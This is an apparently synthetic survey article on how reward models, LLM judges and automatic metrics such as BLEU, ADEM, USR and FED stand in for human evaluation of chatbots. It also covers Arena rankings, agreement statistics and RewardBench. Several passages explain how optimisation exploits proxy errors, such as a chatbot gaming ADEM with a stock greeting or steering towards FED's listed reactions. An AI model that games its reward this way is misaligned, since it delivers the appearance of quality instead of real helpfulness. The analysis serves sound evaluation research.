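# Reward models, language-model judges and automatic metrics as substitutes for human evaluation of chatbots

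## What human evaluation measures and what a substitute must reproduce

Most requests people make of a chatbot have no single correct answer. A cover letter or an explanation of inflation can be good in many ways, and the standard is whether people find it good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". For *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), graduate students compared pairs of answers and checked the facts in them, which took three to five minutes per pair. At that rate, ten thousand comparisons take 500 to 830 hours, and a developer may want that many for each new version of a model.

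Developers therefore score most answers automatically. An automatic score that stands in for a human judgement of quality is a proxy. Some proxies come from reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give each response a number that predicts preference. Others come from LLM judges, which are language models that grade a response or pick the better of two. Response length can also serve as a crude proxy. How good a proxy is depends on what the human procedure measures.

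### How people judge chatbots

In a rating, a person reads one response and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the person reads two responses to the same prompt and only has to say which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A win rate doesn't show whether the winning answers were good, but people can compare answers even if their standards differ.

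With an expert rubric, specialists grade each response along the dimensions listed in a written standard. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses reviewers who grade blind. It also tests agreement on the most important decision in German marking, whether the work reaches the pass mark, *ausreichend*.

The best-known public vote is Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a Berkeley research project in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting or vote that the left answer is better, the right one is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at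 least 1,000 votes and a stable rating before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and they noted that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

Arena voters can make an absolute judgement by choosing "both are bad" or a relative one by choosing one side. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used this distinction to test whether human standards stay constant. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.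 Harder prompts might explain some of the rise, and the vote log contains no prompt text, so the controls for difficulty rely on tags. However, the same voter also grew harsher on the same pair. A proxy that learned what counts as "acceptable" from 2023 labels would therefore reproduce an outdated standard.

### How votes become a ranking

Raw win rates make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents looks strong. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 that gives every model one score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

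P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1.1 gives 75%, because e^1.1 is about 3 and odds of three to one correspond to a probability of 75%.

Suppose voters have compared each pair of three models, A, B and C, a hundred times, with no ties. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. The best-fitting scores are then 0.31 for B and 1.29 for A.

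| Match | Votes for the first model | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75 of 100 | 73% |
| B against C | 60 of 100 | 58% |
| A against C | 76 of 100 | 78% |

The votes are slightly inconsistent. The first two results imply that A should beat C 82% of the time, but A won only 76%. One score per model cannot reproduce all three results exactly, so the fitted scores only approximate them. The ranking is A, B, C.

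These scores can be converted to the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes a sample ranking that gives OpenAI's o3 1079 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 1061, with uncertainty intervals that do not overlap. That 18-point lead means that voters prefer o3 about 53 times in 100. A proxy must detect margins this small to reproduce the order of models near the top.

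### Why human labels are noisy

People often disagree about which answer is better. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues collected votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, two people who both named a winner agreed 81% of the time. When ties counted as a third option, agreement fell to 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Evaluators agree more often when the models they compare are further apart in quality. When Chiang and colleagues checked Arena votes, two experts agreed on 89.8% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but on 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Arena's visitors agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no true answer, where a reader could argue for either response. They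 attributed the extra disagreement between visitors and experts mainly to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

This noise limits how often a proxy can agree with a person. If a share p of people, at least half, prefers one response of a pair, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect proxy, which always picks the majority's choice, agrees with a random person with probability p. If every question were equally contested, 81% agreement between people would mean p = 0.89, so a perfect proxy would reach 89%. If people were unanimous on 62% of the questions and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 81% of the time, but a perfect proxy would reach only 81%. The real ceiling is somewhere between these two figures.

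A proxy can agree with people slightly more often than they agree with one another, as some LLM judges do, without having any information they lack. Collecting several votes per item raises the highest agreement a proxy can reach, because the majority or average is more stable than one person's vote. *BenGER* therefore reports the reliability of both a single reviewer and the reviewers' pooled grade as context for interpreting a judge's agreement.

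### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

Exact match is the share of items on which the proxy and the person give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept their own proportion of each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

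The same 85% agreement between a person and a proxy can give different values of kappa, depending on how often they choose the first response. If both choose it half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If both choose it 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53. On the verbal scale in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the first kappa is "substantial" agreement and the second is "moderate".

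In 200 comparisons with the 80% split, the person prefers the second response 40 times, and the proxy also picks it in 25 of those. With the even split, the person prefers it 100 times, and the proxy agrees in 85. A useless proxy that always picked the first response would score 80% exact match on the skewed set, with a kappa of 0.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, because very lopsided labels lower it even when raters rarely disagree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and uses alternatives such as PABAK instead. With two options, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, so it is 0.70 in both cases above. Reporting the label split alongside kappa settles most disputes about how to interpret it.

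Ties can also make agreement figures hard to compare. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports 84.9% exact match and a kappa of 0.51 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, and presents the gap as the effect of correcting for chance. But the exact-match figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and the paper describes no such exclusion for kappa. It also describes the labels as balanced between first, second and tie, which puts expected agreement near one third. A kappa of 0.51 then corresponds to about 67% raw agreement rather than 84.9%, and the ties probably account for much of the gap.

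On graded scales, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, while weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge matched the experts' consensus exactly on 66.7% of scores on a five-level scale, but weighted kappa was 0.84 because most misses were small. Weighted kappa between pairs of the five experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

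### Agreement on single answers and on whole models

The discussion above covers item-level agreement, which is agreement on single responses or comparisons. System-level agreement is whether the proxy puts whole models in the same order as people do. It is usually measured with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on the differences between each model's rank under the proxy and its rank under human evaluation. Neither measure detects a constant offset, so a judge that scores every answer one point lower than people do still gets a perfect rank correlation.

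A proxy can agree poorly with people on individual comparisons and still rank models correctly. Suppose that people prefer model A's answers to model B's 70% of the time, and that the proxy gets each verdict wrong at random 30% of the time. Its kappa with the human verdicts would be only 0.36, and it would lower A's win rate from 70% to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. But the sampling error over 1,000 comparisons is about 1.6 points, so the proxy would still rank A first almost every time.

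That depends on the errors being random. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Arena battles between nine models and compared the verdicts with the human votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an item-level kappa of only 0.30 but a tau of 0.89, which means it put two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 15 wrong pairs. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Each battle had a single vote, so voter noise lowers every kappa in the study, and a ranking of nine models is coarse. Even so, the errors behind poor item-level agreement are not always harmless. When a judge's errors favour particular models, adding comparisons makes the wrong order look more certain without correcting it.

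High rank correlations can also mislead. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search systems, points out that comparing a large and varied set of systems inflates them. For example, if a proxy ranks ten models correctly except that it orders the top four at random, it gets about three of the 45 pairs wrong, for a tau of about 0.87. Its tau is about 0 among those top four, which are the models a buyer would consider.

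### Measuring, selecting and training

How much an error matters depends on what the proxy is for. Suppose one response in a hundred has a flaw that makes the proxy score it above all the others.

When a developer uses the proxy to measure a finished model, that flaw distorts one score in a hundred. This barely changes the average, and it skews the comparison with another model only if one of them has the flaw more often.

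Selecting among responses is riskier. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy's error rate per response is still 1%, but keeping the highest score selects for those errors. The chance that at least one flawed response appears, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%, with n = 16, and 63% with n = 100.

Training shifts the policy (the chatbot model that produces the responses) towards whatever the proxy rewards, so the share of flawed responses rises above 1%. If each round of training doubled the odds of a flawed response, seven rounds would raise the share from 1% to 56%, and the proxy's average score would rise throughout. An error rate measured before training therefore applies to a mix of responses that the policy no longer produces.

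### Two meanings of "reference-free"

Researchers call a score "reference-free" in two unrelated senses. In one sense, the score is computed without a reference answer, which is a known good answer to compare the response with. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes such a reward as R(q, r), where q is the question and r is the response. A reward that uses a reference answer is written R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground truth. For example, a program might check the final number in a maths solution against the answer key.

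The other sense concerns a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. Some scores compare a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the frozen copy. Such a score is called an implicit reward because it is computed from a language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. It requires the frozen copy but no reference answer. The maths checker requires an answer key but no reference model, and an ordinary reward model requires neither to score a response.

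## Word-overlap scores and early learned metrics for dialogue

The first widely used automatic scores for chatbots required a reference answer. In the early 2010s, researchers who trained chatbots on Twitter conversations needed a quick way to compare versions, so they borrowed BLEU from machine translation and later ROUGE from text summarisation. Both count the words that a response shares with the reference. Learned metrics appeared from 2017 onwards. Reward models and LLM judges have since replaced all of these scores for open-ended chat, but they have some of the same failures.

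### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU dates from 2002 and compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, it takes the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and each n-gram in the reference can match only once. The score combines these shares:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share for single words, p₂ the share for pairs, and so on, usually up to N = 4. The factor b is a brevity penalty. Without it, a very short response could score well with a few safe words. It is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

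ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE family of scores from 2004, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference (recall) and by the length of the response (precision), then combines the two in a harmonic mean.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie tonight, and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The table shows scores, calculated without punctuation, for the paper's example of a good chatbot reply and for a muddled reply made up for comparison.

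| Reply | Words also in the reference | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I hate active stuff, let's do something." | 7 of 7 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

For the muddled reply, p₁ is 7/7 and p₂ is 4/6. The reply has seven words and the reference has nine, so b = e^(1 − 9/7) = 0.75, and BLEU-2 is 0.75 × √(1 × 4/6) = 0.61. The longest shared sequence has six words, which gives recall of 6/9, precision of 6/7 and ROUGE-L of 0.75. The good reply scores zero on both metrics because it accepts the suggestion and the reference declines it.

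This matters much less in translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning and acceptable versions tend to share words. The original BLEU paper reported a system-level correlation of 0.99 with human judgement across five translation systems. This result made BLEU look like a safe choice for chatbots.

### What BERTScore changes

BERTScore addresses the problem that two texts can mean the same thing in different words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) point out in *BERTScore* that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

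BERTScore replaces exact word matching with a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. The embeddings come from BERT, a pretrained language model, and depend on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" has different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". BERTScore compares every word in the response with every word in the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Precision averages each response word's similarity to its closest match in the reference. Recall does the same for each reference word and its closest match in the response, and the final score is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

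Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore correlated better with human judgement than existing metrics on translation and image captioning. But it still measures similarity to one reference. It can match "imported" with "foreign", but it can also penalise a reasonable reply whose meaning differs from the reference, such as one that declines an invitation when the reference accepts it.

### The 2016 test on dialogue

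Liu and colleagues compared the borrowed scores with human ratings on two kinds of conversation, casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. For each kind, they took 20 conversations with five candidate replies each: one random line from elsewhere in the data, three replies from chatbot models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others.

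The table gives Spearman correlations across the 100 replies in each dataset.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies, a correlation below about 0.2 is indistinguishable from zero, so no score had a detectable correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. The replies ranged from random lines to human writing, which should have made the good ones easy to pick out. BLEU-4's result on Twitter is also weaker than it looks, because the correlation came from a smoothing constant that lets shorter matches count a little. Replies almost never share four consecutive words with the reference, so only four had a BLEU-4 above one billionth.

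Even these figures were too high, because the Twitter data had a speaker tag at the start of each message and BLEU counted the tags as matching words. When Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, removed the tags, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.07 and no overlap score had a significant correlation. On 4,104 newly rated Twitter replies, the correlation was 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.06 for ROUGE.

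The invalid scores could still produce convincing results. The averaged-embedding score had no detectable relation to human ratings, but on Ubuntu it was 0.650 for one retrieval chatbot and 0.571 for a simpler one, with margins of error of 0.003. A developer would have reported that difference as a clear win.

Overlap scores are also easy to exploit. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) tested a program that always returned the ten most common tokens in a dataset, including "i", "the" and a full stop. It scored 25.6 on word-overlap F-1, the harmonic mean of word precision and recall, which was 3.6 points higher than a trained model's score.

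### ADEM, a metric trained on human ratings

Lowe and colleagues proposed learning the score from people instead. Their metric, ADEM, takes the conversation so far, a reference reply and the chatbot's reply, and predicts a human rating from 1 to 5. A neural network turns each of the three texts into a vector, and ADEM computes:

score = (cᵀMx + rᵀNx − α) / β

The vectors c, r and x represent the conversation, the reference and the chatbot's reply. The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how well it matches the reference. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to minimise the squared difference between the scores and human ratings, while the constants α and β put the scores on the rating scale. The training set had 2,872 rated replies from three chatbot models and from people.

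On 616 test replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version that ignored the conversation reached 0.35. Another that ignored the reference reached 0.37, so the reference helped, but most of the correlation remained without it.

ADEM was much weaker on new chatbots, where developers need a metric to work. Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out all the replies from one source and then testing it on those replies. The correlation averaged 0.15 and was 0.03 for one of the chatbots. The drop could be partly because replies from a single source vary less in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

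Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then tested it on Twitter conversations whose reference replies people had rated highly. ADEM gave these references an average of only 2.75, and most of its scores fell close to that value. A narrow range does no harm if the order is right, but the order was wrong too:

- A reference with its words reversed beat the original 49% of the time, so word order hardly affected which one won.
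- Repeating the conversation back as the reply averaged 3.03, higher than the genuine replies.
- The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" beat the reference in 87% of conversations.

A chatbot optimised against ADEM could therefore have learned to greet everyone with the same sentence. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM's predictions stayed close to the average, which they attributed to training with squared error, because it heavily penalises extreme scores that turn out to be wrong. Sai and colleagues attributed the problem to ADEM's formula, which is linear in x and, they argued, pushes the vectors for different replies close together.

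### USR and FED, which need no reference answer

USR scores a chatbot's reply based on the conversation and any background text the reply should draw on, such as a fact or a description of the speaker. Mehri and Eskenazi built it on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the type of conversation under test. To check fluency, one part of USR hides each word of the reply in turn and measures the probability RoBERTa assigns to it. Another part estimates the probability that the reply is the real continuation of the conversation rather than a random line. A regression combines these sub-scores into an overall quality score. Its weights come from human ratings, so USR is not entirely "unsupervised", although the paper describes it that way.

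Mehri and Eskenazi compared USR with older metrics on two datasets: Topical-Chat, in which speakers discuss a given fact, and PersonaChat, in which they play an assigned character. METEOR in the table is an overlap score that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
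| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| One annotator against another | 0.72 | 0.66 |

BERTScore did no better than METEOR here, so matching words by similarity rather than exact form did not make up for having a single reference. USR did better than both, but its scores agreed with human ratings much less than people agreed with each other. USR also ranked the sources of replies in the same order as the human raters did on both datasets, but there were at most five sources, and on Topical-Chat four were the same model with different sampling settings.

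USR's parts did not transfer reliably between datasets. The fluency check correlated with overall quality at 0.31 on Topical-Chat and 0.08 on PersonaChat. On PersonaChat, USR's correlation with how interesting people found a reply was only 0.02. Mehri and Eskenazi advised against using USR to claim that one system is better than another, and were particularly concerned about chatbots that resemble the models inside USR.

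The same researchers, Mehri and Eskenazi, also built FED, which scores a reply by how a listener might react to it (*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, 2020). FED uses DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, to calculate how likely particular responses are to follow the conversation and the reply. To score interest, it adds the log-probabilities of positive reactions such as "Wow! Very interesting." and subtracts those of negative ones such as "That's really boring." It scores eighteen qualities this way, eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations, and averages them for an overall score at each level.

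The test used 124 conversations, each rated by five people. FED's overall score correlated at 0.21 with ratings of single replies and 0.44 with ratings of whole conversations. These were the best results from four versions of DialoGPT, and they came from the version on which the researchers had tuned the reactions, using ten of the conversations. The other three versions gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.12 on single replies.

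For single replies, FED's scores correlated best with human ratings of interest, at about 0.4. For relevance and correctness, the correlations of three of the four versions were close to zero. For whole conversations, FED did best on how deeply the chatbot discussed a topic, at about 0.5. Mehri and Eskenazi argued that this was because Reddit users often react to whether a comment is interesting but rarely remark that it is consistent or easy to understand. They also warned that a chatbot could game FED by steering towards the listed reactions.

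### Why a metric without a reference is a model of the task

USR and FED don't depend on a single reference answer, but Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that reference-free metrics favor some systems regardless of quality. A text generator scores possible outputs for an input and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores outputs for an input, so adding a search turns it into a generator. If the search always finds the highest-scoring output, that generator gets the best possible score on the metric by definition. Systems that resemble the metric's underlying model therefore have an advantage, whether or not they are better. A metric that requires a reference can't be used as a generator in this way, because new inputs don't come with references.

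This argument alone doesn't prove that the metric is bad. A flawless human panel's ratings would also depend only on the input and the output, and the output it rated highest would be excellent. The harm comes from errors in the metric that a search can find, so most of the evidence against the metric comes from the experiments.

Deutsch and colleagues tested two translation metrics and one for summaries. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so an ordinary search with that model finds high-scoring outputs. In one German sentence, a man is not ill but has a "Kater", which means both a hangover and a tomcat. The search produced "he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation at −1.6. For German to English, all but one of the competing systems scored higher than the human translations.

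The second metric, COMET-QE, was trained on human ratings of translations. Deutsch and colleagues used it for a form of best-of-n on an existing system's translations, raising the best German-to-English score from 0.347 to 0.478. COMET-QE was less likely to score machine output above human translations, probably because its training data included human ratings of both.

When Deutsch and colleagues scored the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics, many were average or worse. They did not have people rate these outputs, and they did not test chat. They recommend using metrics that need no reference answer to diagnose how a model behaves, not as a target for progress. The same argument applies to reward models and to LLM judges that see no reference answer. The metrics also favoured systems similar to themselves, as LLM judges were later found to favour related models.

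### What replaced these scores, and where overlap survives

In 2016, Liu and colleagues suggested that learning to evaluate conversation might be no easier than learning to hold one. If so, good automatic evaluators could not be built before good chatbots. Reward models, like ADEM, learn from human judgments, but they do not need a reference answer. LLM judges, like FED, draw on what a general language model has already learned, but developers can ask the judge for a verdict instead of inferring one from the probability of a follow-up such as "Wow!". Developers now evaluate open-ended chat with reward models, LLM judges and human votes such as Arena's, where they once used BLEU.

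Overlap and embedding scores are still used for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where a reference narrows down what a good output looks like. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes comparison with human-written references as the most common automatic approach across text generation, but notes that references for dialogue are hard to create. BERTScore is also used to evaluate newer language-model systems. For example, *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) uses it to compare generated text about air quality during the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires with a reference text.

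## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, whereas ADEM learned from ratings of single replies. Developers use them to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data. Reward models are also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

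### From human choices to a score

A person compares two chatbot responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". A training set contains many thousands of these pairs. Skywork-Reward-Preference, an open dataset described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), has about 80,000. Some datasets take their labels from language models or answer checkers instead of people, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *RewardBench 2* (2025), so a reward model can end up imitating another substitute for human judgment.

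The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r. Training then uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's leaderboard, except that the scores belong to individual responses instead of whole models. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice:

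loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

| The person chooses | Loss | Pull on each score |
|---|---|---|
| A | ln(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.37 | 0.31 |
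| B | ln(1 + e^0.8) = 1.17 | 0.69 |

Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's. The pull in the last column is the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response being chosen. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

If people disagree about a pair of responses, A and B, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals the share of people who prefer it. For a share of 70%, A's score must be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. If everyone prefers A, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

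### Why only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for the carpet prompt wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so training doesn't determine where zero falls for each prompt. If a cleaning tip scores 3 and a poem written for another prompt scores 1, the tip isn't necessarily the better response. For the same reason, there is no particular score above which a response is good.

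Each prompt's offset doesn't affect best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. It also cancels out when two chatbots' average scores are compared on the same prompts. But averages over different sets of prompts aren't comparable. A developer who discards everything in a dataset below a fixed score may remove prompts with a low offset instead of bad responses.

### Reward models that write out their reasoning

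A single number doesn't show why one response scored higher. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of the responses and then gives a verdict. It works much like an LLM judge, but developers usually train it for the task. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first relied on prompts alone, then trained models on example critiques and preference pairs, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of this last approach, the model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

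Many of these models compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately, so training a chatbot with them requires a second response for comparison. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each of the chatbot's responses with one written in advance by another model. The chatbot received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its response and −1 otherwise.

### RewardBench

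Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Its four main categories contain 2,985 pairs of responses. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher than the other, so guessing gives 50%.

| Category | Pairs | Why the chosen response counts as better |
|---|---|---|
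| Chat | 358 | It comes from a stronger model or has a much higher rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | In most pairs, it follows the prompt, while the rejected response looks good but misses the point |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Its code or mathematics is correct, while the rejected response has an error |

Most RewardBench labels follow from how the researchers built the pair, and people then checked those labels rather than voting on which response they preferred. Lambert and colleagues wanted a verifiable reason for each label because human preference data is noisy. On older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%. RewardBench includes four of these older sets as a fifth category, with half the weight of each of the others.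 The main categories therefore test whether a reward model can detect known flaws, not whether it agrees with people about ordinary responses, which is harder to score.

The best model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B was right on 91% of one set of ordinary chat comparisons, but on only 31% of pairs in which the rejected response answered a similar but different prompt, much worse than guessing. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues also tested chat models by their implicit rewards when the reference model was available.

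RewardBench soon became too easy. The ten models in the main comparison of *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) all score between 89% and 94.3% on it. Its prompts also overlapped with some training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward-Preference removed 4,957 pairs from the dataset for this reason.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests that people made to chatbots. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

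Malik and colleagues labelled responses differently depending on the category. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied. For mathematics, they provisionally treated the most common answer among many responses as correct, then checked every item by hand. The remaining categories cover safety, staying on topic and ties. The prompts come mostly from real users, but the labels measure correctness more than taste.

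The ties category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one. It should also give the correct colors similar scores, which differ by less than the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Otherwise, training would teach the chatbot to favor one correct color for no reason.

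Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scored 95.0 on the first and 76.5 on the second, where it got only 41.9% of the precise-instruction items right.

Published scores on RewardBench 2 are not always comparable. *R-Align* splits each item into three pairs and leaves out ties, which brings the score for random guessing back up to 50%. The generative reward model RRM-32B scores 88.5% in this version but 70.1% in *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses the benchmark's usual format.

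Reward models are much less accurate when the labels are human preferences. PPE Preference has 16,038 pairs for testing agreement with human preferences, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Lai and colleagues tested three published generative reward models on it, including RRM-32B, and each agreed with the human choice about 65% of the time. Part of the shortfall is because people disagree with each other.

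### Which reward models lead

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open models from 2025, still leads among reward models that output a single score. The table shows results from *Skill-RM*. RM-Bench tests whether style interferes with a model's scoring of content, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the factually or logically correct response.

| Model | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
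|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Score | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning and verdict | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Verdict based on written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

The Skywork model in the first row has about 8 billion parameters but beats a 70-billion-parameter model on all three benchmarks. Only *Skill-RM*'s own system has a higher average in this comparison. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an RM-Bench score of 96.0 for a version of the Skywork model that was trained on more data and has "40M" in its name.

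The best choice depends on the task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) proposes judging responses against learned written criteria. On RewardBench 2, this method scored 81.9 for precise instructions, compared with 64.1 for Skywork. Skywork, which had been trained on a dedicated set of safety preferences, scored 96.7 for safety, compared with 72.4 for the new method. These comparisons mostly cover openly published models and general chatbots used as judges, so they don't show how good the private reward models of large AI companies are.

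### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores pick better responses in best-of-n sampling. A chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the average results of their picks was 0.87. Most of the seven tests cover mathematics, code, factual questions and other tasks with checkable answers, so this result is weaker evidence about open-ended chat.

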